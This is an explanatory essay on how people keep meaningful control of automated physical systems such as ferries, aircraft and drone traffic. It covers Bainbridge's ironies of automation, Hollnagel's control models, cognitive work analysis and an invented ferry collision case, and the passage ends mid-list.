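# Designing work so that people keep meaningful control of automated physical systems

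## Operators, automation and the demand for human control

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and act on a physical process. Examples include automated ferries, refineries, airliners on autopilot and cars that keep their own lane. Most of these systems still have an operator, the person who runs or supervises the system while it works, and employers, regulators and passengers generally expect that person to be in charge. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have given different accounts of what being in charge can mean when software handles most of the control. These accounts lead to different displays, staffing and rules about who is to blame.

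Machines are taking over perception and decision-making from people, as well as physical work. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) describes this shift in cars, cockpits, operating rooms and crisis management. People then deal with the system through analysis and planning and rarely touch the low-level controls. As an example of the risks, the paper cites several aircraft crashes that happened because the pilot was mistaken about the autopilot's state.

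### From the control loop to supervisory control

Control of a physical process runs in a loop. An automated ferry crossing a harbour, for example, starts with the goal of following a set route at a set speed while keeping clear of other traffic. Sensors such as cameras, radar and satellite positioning measure where the ferry is and what is around it. Software then compares these measurements with the goal and decides what to do. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method for ships, which simulates a limited set of courses and speeds at every step and gives each a penalty that combines the risk of collision, breaches of the traffic rules at sea and the effort of the manoeuvre. The thrusters then act on the option with the lowest penalty. The ferry moves, the sensors measure the result, and this feedback starts the next round. If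 a current has pushed the ferry two metres off its route, the sensors detect the error and the software corrects it in the next round.

Under manual control, a person operates the machine directly as part of the control loop. Supervisory control moves the person outside that loop. The operator sets goals for the automation, watches it and intervenes, while the automation does the moment-to-moment work. This creates two loops, a fast one on the machine and a slow one through the operator.

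In research on undersea manipulators in the late 1970s, an operator led a mechanical arm through the job of taking a nut off a bolt, stored the steps, and could then run the whole job with one button. After each turn, the arm tugged at the nut. If the force passed a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm kept unscrewing. The operator could interrupt at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. This arrangement suits remote work because the fast feedback stays on the machine, so a delay in the communication link slows the operator down without making the machine unstable.

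Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided the range from manual to automatic control into ten levels, and many later scales derive from theirs. At level 1 the person does the whole job except the execution, which is handed to the computer. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one that the person may decline. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it gives notice and then acts unless the person stops it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the computer reports afterwards always, on request, or when its own rules require it. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to act at all. The scale classifies systems by who chooses and who can veto, but it does not specify what the person must know to use the veto well or how much warning is enough.

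### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what remains for the operator to do once the automation works. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. The resulting job is an arbitrary collection of tasks, and perhaps nobody has thought about how to support it. Its two main parts are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

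Operators need regular practice to stay able to take over from an automated system. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need more skill during a takeover than on an ordinary day, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

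Operators also need shorter-term knowledge about the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must respond immediately to an alarm in an automated plant has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought it nearly hopeless to expect operators to monitor an automated system effectively. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more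 serious problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where managers had to be present through the night because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, published the same year (1983), also described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

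Bainbridge recommended alarms, practice on simulators or a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, and automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She did not conclude that engineers should stop automating. She argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, with no role for the operator. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

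Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and on observation and reports no new experiment, so separate evidence is needed on how much skill operators really lose. But it is easy to find automation today that leaves operators the cases it cannot handle. Ship collision-avoidance software, as Christensen and colleagues point out, works on geometry. It does not interpret a flag that means a diver is in the water, or a boat on fire, so the operator ashore has to deal with those cases. They propose an AI model that uses the camera image to pick one cautious manoeuvre from a short list of pre-checked ones, or to hold the vessel in place, until the operator takes over. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the understanding of slower, stronger ones. Such a system could give the operator valuable time, but if Bainbridge is right, it will also leave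 the operator with rarer and stranger cases than before.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 coined it, according to both the group itself and UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. One of the concept's originators, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, credits the group's head, Richard Moyes, and gives the year as 2013. In a paper for UN talks on these weapons, Article 36 (2016) based the demand on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. "Meaningful" refers to a threshold above that level of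 control, and the group left states to negotiate exactly where it lies. The elements it proposed were predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability that extends to those who make and maintain the system. The demand then spread to civilian machinery. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, used it as a framework for self-driving cars. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2022) planned guidelines based on it for oil and gas and other safety-critical industries, and Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* applies it to remotely operated vessels.

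The meaning of "meaningful human control" has changed as the term has spread. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define it as the ability of a system of humans, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of what humans can do. They want people to remain engaged and able to intervene. An author at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law holds that the control consists of processes and rules, and that physical control over the weapon is irrelevant. An organisation could satisfy one of these demands and fail the other. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, starts from these seemingly diverging uses.

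### The ferry case

MF Estelle, which *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries* calls the world's first commercial autonomous passenger ferry, began service in Stockholm in 2023. According to the paper, the launch added urgency to plans for a shore centre where fewer supervisors would manage several vessels at lower cost.

It is unsettled whether one person can safely supervise several vessels. Shore centres still mostly assign one operator to one vessel, and Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several robustly in realistic conditions. The closest experiment is reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). It put 32 people, some navigators and some video gamers, in charge of either one or three simulated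 vessels (autonomous ferries, according to the experiment's dataset). Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. They did worse with three vessels, with less time, and without decision-support software. Watching passively for thirty minutes rather than five affected their boredom but made little difference to their performance. Bainbridge put the limit of attention at about thirty minutes, though, so the experiment did not test performance well beyond that limit. It varied five factors with two settings each, giving 32 possible combinations and about one participant for each, so it is better evidence for the factors' separate effects than for how they combine.

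In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July. It covers only cargo ships, not ferries. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), and the agency expects a mandatory code to enter into force in 2032. The earlier draft that Christensen and colleagues worked from required that a person be able to override the navigation system at any moment, and that the system not change the voyage plan without the operator's approval.

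In an invented case, one operator ashore supervises three automated passenger ferries. The operator has approved the plan and has a working override. An alarm sounds 90 seconds before one of the ferries would hit a kayak. A stop command can prevent the collision only if the operator gives it at least 40 seconds before impact. The operator therefore has a time budget of 50 seconds, which is the time left to notice, understand and decide before it is too late to act. The operator presses stop after 60 seconds, too late to prevent the collision.

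Some of the background to those 60 seconds goes back hours or weeks. The operator had approved the route that morning. The display shows the ferries' positions but not their stopping distances. The week before, a supplier had changed the obstacle classifier, the software that sorts sensor readings into categories such as boats, buoys and swimmers. The supplier told the company about the change, but nobody told the operator. The company had also chosen to assign three ferries to each operator.

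Specialists in different fields use different tests to judge whether the operator was in control. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, which studies people, machines and their work as one system, ask whether the operator, the ferries and the shore centre together could keep ahead of events. In cognitive work analysis, a method from the same field, control depends on whether the operator could see the limits of safe operation, including stopping distances, and was free to choose how to act within them. Human factors engineers require enough time to act and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. An operator who needs 60 seconds and has 50 does not meet that requirement. Some moral philosophers would say that people had control only if the ferry's behaviour responded to the relevant human reasons, such as the safety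 of the kayaker (the tracking condition), and could be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition). Specialists in work design find the operator in control only if the information, time and authority that the company provided matched the operator's responsibility.

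## Control as something people and machines do together

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of cognitive systems engineering, hold that people and machines achieve control together, as a "joint cognitive system". According to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a cognitive system can change its behaviour based on experience to meet "anti-entropic" needs, which roughly means keeping things from drifting into disorder. Most living things and some machines fit this definition. A joint cognitive system is in control when it keeps a process within bounds despite disturbances. On an airliner, it consists of the two pilots, the autopilot and the other technical systems.

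Function allocation, an older approach, divides tasks between people and machines. Its classic tool is a pair of lists that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951, showing what people do better and what machines do better. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, explain why such a neat division fits modern control rooms badly. A control room may contain several automated systems that arrived at different times and do not exchange information. An operator may also act on the process at the same moment as the automation. When air traffic controllers get a new tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft, they keep the old displays and have to choose where to look when time is short. Testing the operator and each machine separately would not show whether the controllers and their tools can together keep aircraft apart.

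Hollnagel and Woods's view also changes what counts as good performance. Engineers can compare a fully specified machine with its specification and call any difference a failure. *The Human in Control* argues that most systems of people and technology are underspecified, so engineers cannot judge them this way. It is better to judge them by how well they cope with complexity.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

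The theoretical argument for considering people and machines together comes from the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Hollnagel explains in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* that a regulator must have enough variety to handle every state that the system it controls can get into. A regulator can be a device or a person, such as a pilot.

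In the table below, eight disturbances (D1 to D8) can affect a process, and the controller has four responses (R1 to R4). The letters stand for outcomes. No letter appears twice in a column, so no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | **a** | h | g | f |
| D2 | b | **a** | h | g |
| D3 | c | b | **a** | h |
| D4 | d | c | b | **a** |
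| D5 | **e** | d | c | b |
| D6 | f | **e** | d | c |
| D7 | g | f | **e** | d |
| D8 | h | g | f | **e** |

Suppose that only outcome a is safe. The controller can get a for D1 to D4 by choosing a different response each time. The rows for D5 to D8 contain no a, and the most consistent result the controller can get in them is e. No set of choices can give the same outcome for all eight disturbances, because each outcome appears at most once per column and four responses can therefore produce it for at most four disturbances. At least two outcomes remain. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses can remove 2, and 1 remains.

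Designers can reduce the remaining variation in outcomes by giving the controller more possible responses or by keeping disturbances out, as a ferry company does when it cancels crossings in a storm. The controller must also be able to tell disturbances apart. If two disturbances that need different responses look the same on a display, the operator has to respond to both in the same way, and the outcomes will differ.

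The condition about the columns is demanding, and real equipment often fails to meet it. An emergency stop brings a ferry to rest whether the obstacle is a kayak or a floating log, so one response covers many disturbances. A company therefore cannot use the law to work out how many responses its shore centre needs. The law does support Hollnagel and Woods's argument, because people and software bring different responses. Software can continuously correct the drift of three ferries at once, which no operator could do, while an operator can recognise a diver's flag. According to *Complexity*, an article on general systems theory, the law also implies that correcting deviations from a set value, as a thermostat does, cannot deal with the unanticipated variation in complex work.

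### How available time changes the kind of control

A response is useful only if there is time to choose it. Hollnagel's contextual control model puts people's understanding into the control loop. A crew's understanding of the situation guides its actions, and feedback about what happens next changes that understanding. The model has four modes, which differ in how the joint system chooses its next action. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, used these criteria to recognise them:

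| Mode | Goals | Time available, as the crew experiences it | Evaluation of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit or association |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans or experience |
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models or predictions |

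As time runs short, people stop predicting and rely on plans they already know. With less time still, they follow the most obvious cue, and eventually they act almost at random. When they have more time, they can return to planning and predicting. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton and colleagues (2001) put teams in charge of a simulated energy distribution system and could reliably sort their behaviour into Hollnagel's four control modes. The teams also moved between modes in the order he had predicted. Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson turned the model into a protocol for observers, who describe a team's activity by its control mode in each time interval instead of marking behaviour as good or bad.

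A crew's decisions can affect how much time it has to act. Woltjer and colleagues studied airline crews in a simulated Boeing 747. A change in the wind forced the crews to abandon a landing, the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike then knocked out one engine and damaged two more. Industry experts scored each crew by the share of expected actions it carried out. One crew turned back towards the runway early, left itself too little time and fell into scrambled control. It scored 14% for managing the engines and 13% for the second approach. Another crew took its time and double-checked its decisions, and it scored 71% and 75% respectively.

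These results fit the model, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. For this comparison, the researchers picked nine of the twelve crews from near the top and bottom of the scores, which makes a pattern look stronger. They also used time as one of the signs of a crew's mode, so a crew in strategic control has plenty of time partly by definition. They ran no statistical test, because the two scales are not comparable measures with equal steps.

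### Four layers of control

One of the 747 crews handled its damaged engines opportunistically while it planned its second approach tactically and then strategically. A single mode cannot describe everything that a joint system is doing at one time. Hollnagel's extended control model therefore has four loops that run simultaneously:

- The tracking layer keeps values on target, for example by adjusting an aircraft's speed. (It has no connection with the philosophers' tracking condition.)
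- The regulating layer sets those target values, for example by deciding to slow down ahead of a turn.
- The monitoring layer follows the plan and revises it, for example by checking the flight path.
- The targeting layer sets the overall goals, such as the destination.

Each layer of control supplies targets to the layers below it, and feedback from lower layers can change the goals of higher ones. People or machines can do the work at each layer, and who does it can change during an event. For example, an autopilot may do the tracking until it fails and a pilot takes over.

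Woltjer and colleagues used the layers to analyse a second experiment, in which ten crews flew a simulated Airbus A330 out of Amsterdam. An engine overheated, lightning damaged the thrust controls, and a storm approached the airport. The crews then had to decide where to land. In the five minutes after cancelling the flight, planning made up 76% of activities among crews that landed in Brussels and 52% among those that landed in Amsterdam. Some of the Amsterdam crews fixated on the engines, the descent and the nearby weather. They discussed where to land only when they were close to the airport, and the storm then surprised them again.

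The experts gave the Brussels crews higher scores for anticipation, but one of the six items they scored was not landing in Amsterdam, so part of the difference comes from how anticipation was scored. The description of how crews lost sight of their options is more useful than the scores. In the 747 experiment, one crew failed in the opposite way, by discussing its engines at length without deciding what to do. Crews did better when decisions at the upper layers led to actions at the lower ones, and when what they noticed while flying led them to reconsider the plan.

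### The Joint Control Framework

The extended control model has no notation to show when things happen. The field also uses other sets of levels, including the abstraction hierarchy, which links a system's physical parts to its purposes. Lundberg and Johansson combined these levels with ideas about situation awareness to make the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing when, and at what level, people and machines interact to control a process.

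The analyst begins with process mapping, which means listing the processes to control and the people and machines that control them. An air traffic controller with two aircraft starts with two processes and tries to merge them into one plan. The analyst must also work out who or what controls whom. When a pilot hears the ground proximity warning "pull up", the machine controls the pilot for that moment, because the pilot has no real alternative but to obey.

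The next step is to find the level at which each interaction takes place. Lundberg and Johansson use six, which they call the levels of autonomy in cognitive control. The top two concern why the system acts, the middle two what it does, and the bottom two how it does it. The examples here come from drone traffic over a city.

| Level | What it concerns | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | What kind of situation this is | Treat an approaching ambulance helicopter as a special case |
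| 5 Effects | Purposes and overall goals | Avoid conflicts between delivery services |
| 4 Values | Measures, priorities and trade-offs | Set a limit on congestion |
| 3 Generic | Reusable plans and functions | Keep other traffic away from delivery hubs |
| 2 Implementations | Fitting a plan to the particular case | Choose the exact position of a no-fly zone |
| 1 Physical | Objects and physical actions | Refuse take-off to one drone |

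In the last step, the analyst draws the episode in a notation called the Score. It has six horizontal lines, one for each level, and time runs from left to right. Marks on the lines show where the operator can receive information (perception points), decide what to do (decision points) and affect the process (action points). A control's level depends on what it changes, so a lever that sets a vehicle's speed belongs on level 1, while an identical lever that sets the balance between two goals belongs on level 4.

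Lundberg and Johansson tried the notation on a landing clearance in a control-tower simulator. The controller first read the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar, a perception point at level 1, and recognised an aircraft ready to land, a decision at level 6. The controller then checked the wind, decided at level 3 that it suited the planned landing, and passed the information to the pilot. Finally, the controller looked along the runway, judged it clear, and gave permission to land. All the perception points were on level 1, while the decisions ranged from level 2 to level 6, so the controller had to supply the missing steps from knowledge and training.

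They compared this with a design concept for managing drones over a city. The operator sees congestion as a heat map, which is information at level 4, and can set a congestion limit at the same level. The automation then stops some drones from taking off. Because the operator perceives, decides and acts at the same level, there is little to work out. But an operator who doubts the automation's choices needs to look down to level 1 to see which drones it has stopped and why. As automation increases, people's task shifts from working out the overall situation from details to finding the details behind an overall picture.

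Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, used the Score to redesign part of a drone traffic system. Controllers can manage only about 7 to 15 ordinary aircraft in a sector by hand, and drones over a city would move across the screen much faster. In their original scenario, drones from two neighbouring delivery hubs kept crossing paths, and an operator separated them during flight. They saw from the timing that the operator would be dealing with conflicts that had already happened. They therefore moved the task to before takeoff, so that the operator could simulate the traffic and change the rules first. This would give the operator prior control, or control exercised before the system acts.

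The researchers played the revised scenario in their simulator and recorded the time of each point. After 16 seconds, the operator noticed that the delivery routes crossed and framed this as a possible conflict. A fast-forward at 1 minute 6 seconds showed where drones would come too close together. At 1 minute 47 seconds, the operator added a zone around each hub that only the hub's own drones could enter. Conflicts remained between the hubs, so the operator moved one service to different altitudes and judged the problem solved after 3 minutes 23 seconds. Most of the work was at levels 2 and 3, but the decisions to intervene depended on level 4 judgements about how many conflicts were acceptable.

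The episode shows how the Score can lead to a design change, but it is not evidence that ordinary operators would keep control of real drone traffic. The researchers ran the simulation themselves, with one main traffic process and no time pressure from drones already in the air. Lundberg and Johansson also acknowledged in 2020 that they had not tested the framework in a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods.

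### Design rules for joint activity

A Score can show that an operator needs information the display does not provide, but the designer still has to decide how to present it. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer fourteen rules of thumb for this work in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them twice after practitioners had used them to evaluate technologies. The rules support five functions of a team.

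To help people detect events, a display should make signals easy to notice and tell apart, and arrange data so that an unusual event forms a visible pattern. To help them make sense of events, it should reflect how complex and uncertain the situation is. A number or an icon may be enough in a stable situation, while an uncertain one calls for a graph that is always visible. The display should also put current data in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can repeatedly set off a hospital alarm, and staff who can see the patient's normal rate will recognise that the threshold is wrong. To help people shift perspective, the display should show the overview and the details at once, and let people move between views without getting lost.

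Three more rules concern people's ability to adapt. First, technology should interrupt no more forcefully than necessary, because a forceful but misleading interruption can make people's decisions much worse. Technology is least forceful when it only displays information, more forceful when it highlights, recommends or interrupts, and most forceful when it takes over. Second, people should be able to take full control. Third, their workload should let them become more or less involved as quickly as the situation requires. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that overloaded people will otherwise be responsible for actions they cannot control.

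The last five rules concern coordination between people and automation. People should be able to see how the automation works in general, why it made its current decision, which mode it is in and what would change that mode, and to predict what it will do next. The display should reveal when the automation's model of the world is wrong, even if the automation cannot detect the error.

Nobody has shown that designs that follow the fourteen rules keep processes under better control, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for that evaluation. The rule that people must always be able to take full control is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to very fast failures.

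### Wrong, strong and silent

The rule about revealing a wrong picture of the world addresses a danger that Dekker and Woods (2024) describe in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. Automation is literal-minded, meaning it cannot check whether its model of the world matches the actual world, so its actions may be right for the model but dangerous in reality. The danger grows when the automation is strong (it has the authority to act on its own) and silent (people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next). It grows further if people cannot easily redirect the automation.

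The main example is two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down when it rose too far. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft. When the sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. It could switch itself back on five seconds after it stopped, and it moved the tail surface faster than the pilots could counter with their electric switches. Before the first crash, pilots did not know the software existed. Boeing then gave crews a procedure that required turning a wheel by hand. In the second crash, the aircraft was moving too fast for this to work, and the only way to restore electric power also reactivated MCAS.

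Dekker and Woods count the software, the sensors, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening as parts of one system, and in the crashes that system plainly failed. Many people claimed afterwards that the automation had not failed, because they counted only the software as the automation. This strongly supports treating people and machines as a joint cognitive system, because a safety review of the software alone could have passed a design that left the pilots no way to recover.

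Dekker and Woods conclude that companies should treat wrong, strong and silent automation as a major type of failure in their risk analyses and tests. The 737 MAX may well have had a basic design flaw that a second sensor and a cross-check would have fixed, but an extra sensor would protect only against a failure that the designers had thought of. Dekker and Woods argue that the danger is general, citing similar accidents in finance and medicine, although we can't tell from a collection of accidents how often automation causes them.

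### Could the system be in control while people do nothing?

If control belongs to the joint system, that system could be in control while its human members do nothing. An automated ferry might cross a harbour for a year without an incident while its operator slept through every shift. The joint system would still have kept the process within bounds, and Hollnagel and Woods's definition doesn't require a person to have contributed. The ferry's safety record would therefore be little evidence that people had kept control.

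Lundberg and Johansson's levels suggest a reply: ask at which level people act. The drone operator who sets a congestion limit does not steer any drones but decides how much traffic the city will have. A pilot who obeys the order to pull up is physically active but decides almost nothing. The air traffic controllers in one of the drone workshops spoke of "The Computer in Brussels", a central automated system whose instructions they followed, so they might be busy all day without controlling the traffic plan.

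However, a person controls a level only if information about it reaches them and they can still change something in time. A manager who set a congestion limit years ago and has never looked at its effects made a decision at level 4, but is not in the loop because they receive no feedback. The sleeping ferry operator does not meet this condition at any level. People also need suitable means at the levels below. Lundberg and colleagues note that an air traffic controller could more easily give an ambulance helicopter its own tube of airspace if the whole system used tubes. Without tubes, the controller may recognise the emergency but have no way to carry out that solution.

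With this condition, the reply can distinguish people who share in control from people who are merely present, but it still does not settle which levels of control people must keep. One company might let its staff set only the overall goals, while another might also let them decide individual manoeuvres. Both could keep their ferries within safe bounds, and Hollnagel and Woods's concept gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

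### The verdict on the ferry case

On this view, the joint system lost control in the ferry case. The stop command was a suitable response, but it took longer than the time budget allowed, so it added nothing to the variety of responses available at that moment. A Score would show perception points at level 1, where the display gave the ferries' positions, and a decision that also depended on the ferry's stopping distance, which the operator had to work out without help.

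The layers of the extended control model can be used to trace the causes of the collision further back, to the company. It set the conditions for the operator's work when it assigned three ferries to one person. It also failed to pass on the supplier's news about the classifier, so the operator had no reason to reconsider how the ferries would detect obstacles. Replacing the operator with a quicker one might have prevented this collision, but it would have left those weaknesses in place.

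The company could strengthen the joint system by showing stopping distances, giving earlier alarms or assigning fewer ferries to each operator. It could also make a ferry slow down automatically when the alarm sounds. If slowing down had given the operator at least ten more seconds, the same stop command would have worked. If the ferry had been able to stop by itself, the joint system could have prevented the collision without any action from the operator. People would still have shared in that control if someone at the company had set the stopping rule, had seen how it worked in practice and could have changed it.

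## Control through seeing the limits of the work and acting on them

A company can write an automatic stopping rule only for situations it has foreseen. Jens Rasmussen, who led a research group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and the engineer Kim Vicente built the other branch of cognitive systems engineering around situations nobody foresees. In their view, people are in control when they can see the limits of the process and choose how to work within them. Hollnagel and Woods ask whether a joint cognitive system keeps a process within bounds, while Rasmussen and Vicente also want the workers to be able to see those bounds.

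### Why Rasmussen's group studied the unforeseen

In the early 1960s, the Risø group worked on the reliability of equipment for nuclear reactors. Naikar (2011) reports in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that the group found accidents still occurred when the hardware was extremely reliable. Rasmussen then analysed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents, and it arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that no designer could have written a procedure for. In nearly all the cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

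That last finding relies on hindsight. An analyst who knows how an accident ended can easily pick out the missing fact, but the worker would have had to find it among many others. Still, the finding suggests that workers need better information about the process, and that more instructions will not protect them from events the instructions leave out.

Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen also studied how people reason about equipment by asking six professional technicians to think aloud while they looked for faults in eight types of electronic instrument. They recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept shifting between thinking about the purpose of the equipment, usually the whole instrument, and thinking about what single physical components were doing. They took many paths to the fault, but Rasmussen could plot all of them on the same map of levels. He proposed that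 such a map could help people reason about faults that nobody had seen before.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three ways people guide their actions. Skill-based behaviour is practised and continuous, like walking or steering a car. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue leads directly to an action, as when a driver stops at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour is step-by-step reasoning from a mental model of the situation. Naikar's example is a driver who works out the travel time to an unfamiliar place from the distance, the traffic and the means of transport.

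A ferry captain uses skill to hold the vessel against a quay by hand and follows a rule when giving way to a vessel on the starboard side. Judging whether a fully loaded ferry can still stop with the current behind it takes knowledge-based reasoning. This reasoning is slow and tiring, but it is the only method left when a situation matches no familiar cue. Designers in this tradition therefore try to let people handle as much as possible through skill and rules, while keeping the information they need for reasoning available.

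### The five phases of cognitive work analysis

Cognitive work analysis is a method for mapping the constraints on work, which are the limits on behaviour that people must respect for the system to perform well. Some constraints concern what is physically possible, and others what is acceptable. A map of constraints leaves people many ways to do the work, including ones the analyst never thought of, whereas a procedure prescribes only one.

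The method has five phases, each of which examines a different kind of constraint:

| Phase | What it examines | Main tool | A question for the ferry company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | Purposes, resources and surroundings | Abstraction hierarchy | What must the ferry achieve, and with what? |
| Control task analysis | What has to be done | Decision ladder | What must happen between noticing an obstacle and avoiding it? |
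| Strategies analysis | Ways of doing it | Information flow map | Is it better to stop, slow down or go round? |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | How people divide and coordinate work | The three tools above | Who may stop a ferry? |
| Worker competencies analysis | Human abilities and limits | Skills, rules and knowledge | What can an operator see at a glance? |

The analysis starts with the process and ends with how the worker thinks. In a passage that Hoff quotes in the *PsychNology Journal*, Vicente warned against asking experienced operators how they picture the process and then drawing that picture on the screen. Operators are often unaware of the gaps in their own mental models, so a designer who copies those models will almost certainly copy the gaps too.

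### An abstraction hierarchy for one ferry

The abstraction hierarchy describes the same system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. A simple version for one of the three ferries might look like this:

| Level | Entries for the ferry |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Carry passengers across the harbour on time without harming anyone |
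| Abstract function | Energy of motion; distance from other vessels; the trade-off between speed and safety |
| Generalised function | Propelling, braking, steering, detecting obstacles |
| Physical function | What the thrusters, batteries, radar, cameras and classifier can do |
| Physical form | The ferry's position and load, where the sensors sit, whether a lens is wet |

A designer can derive a display element by following the links between the levels. The ferry must not hit anyone (functional purpose), so it has to lose its energy of motion before it reaches an obstacle (abstract function). It does this by braking (generalised function) with thrusters that have a limited force (physical function), and the energy depends on how heavily loaded the ferry is (physical form). If the braking force is constant and the drag of the water is ignored, the stopping distance is

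d = vt + mv² / 2F

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking begins, m the mass of the loaded ferry and F the braking force. None of these quantities alone would tell an operator whether the ferry can still stop. The useful quantity is d compared with the distance to the obstacle, so the designer draws d as a bar in front of the ferry on the chart, on the same scale as the obstacles.

Suppose the ferry in the invented case travels at 3 metres per second towards a stationary kayak. When the alarm sounds, 90 seconds before impact, the kayak is 270 metres ahead. The operator has to press stop at least 40 seconds before impact, so the bar is 120 metres long. The gap between its tip and the kayak is 150 metres, which the ferry covers in 50 seconds. When the operator presses stop 60 seconds after the alarm, the kayak is 90 metres away and already inside the bar.

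The bar also shows the operator more than one way to respond. The braking part of the formula depends on the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts that part to a quarter. An operator who is unsure what the object is can slow down, watch the bar shrink, and gain time to find out. An operator would not learn this from an instruction to press stop when the alarm sounds.

### The decision ladder

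The abstraction hierarchy describes the ferry but not the decisions people make about it. Rasmussen drew these decisions as a ladder with two legs. A person climbs the left leg by noticing that something needs attention, gathering information and working out the state of the system. At the top, they predict the consequences, weigh them against their goals and choose a state to aim for. They go down the right leg by choosing a task, planning the steps and carrying them out.

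People work through the whole ladder only when they have to. An experienced operator who recognises a situation can cross directly from the left leg to the right, such as from "kayak inside the bar" to "press stop". This shortcut is rule-based behaviour, while the work at the top of the ladder is knowledge-based. Designers can use the ladder to list what information each step needs and decide whether a person or a machine should do it. In the ferry case, the alarm performed the noticing step, but the display gave no stopping distance, so the operator could not take the shortcut safely.

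### Ecological interface design

*Designing for Adaptation* raises an obvious difficulty with this approach, which is how to design for demands that nobody can predict. Vicente and Rasmussen's answer is ecological interface design, a framework for building displays that show the constraints of the work. These constraints usually stay the same even when the events are new. For example, a ferry must lose its kinetic energy before it can stop, whatever is in its way.

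The framework was also an attempt to bring the benefits of direct manipulation to complex work, as Vicente and Rasmussen explain. Direct manipulation means acting on objects on the screen, for example by dragging a file into a folder. The framework has three principles, one for each kind of behaviour:

- To support skills, let people act directly on the display. The ferry operator could drag the tip of the bar backwards to slow the ferry.
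- To support rules, give each constraint one visible form. The bar touches an obstacle exactly when the ferry can no longer stop in time.
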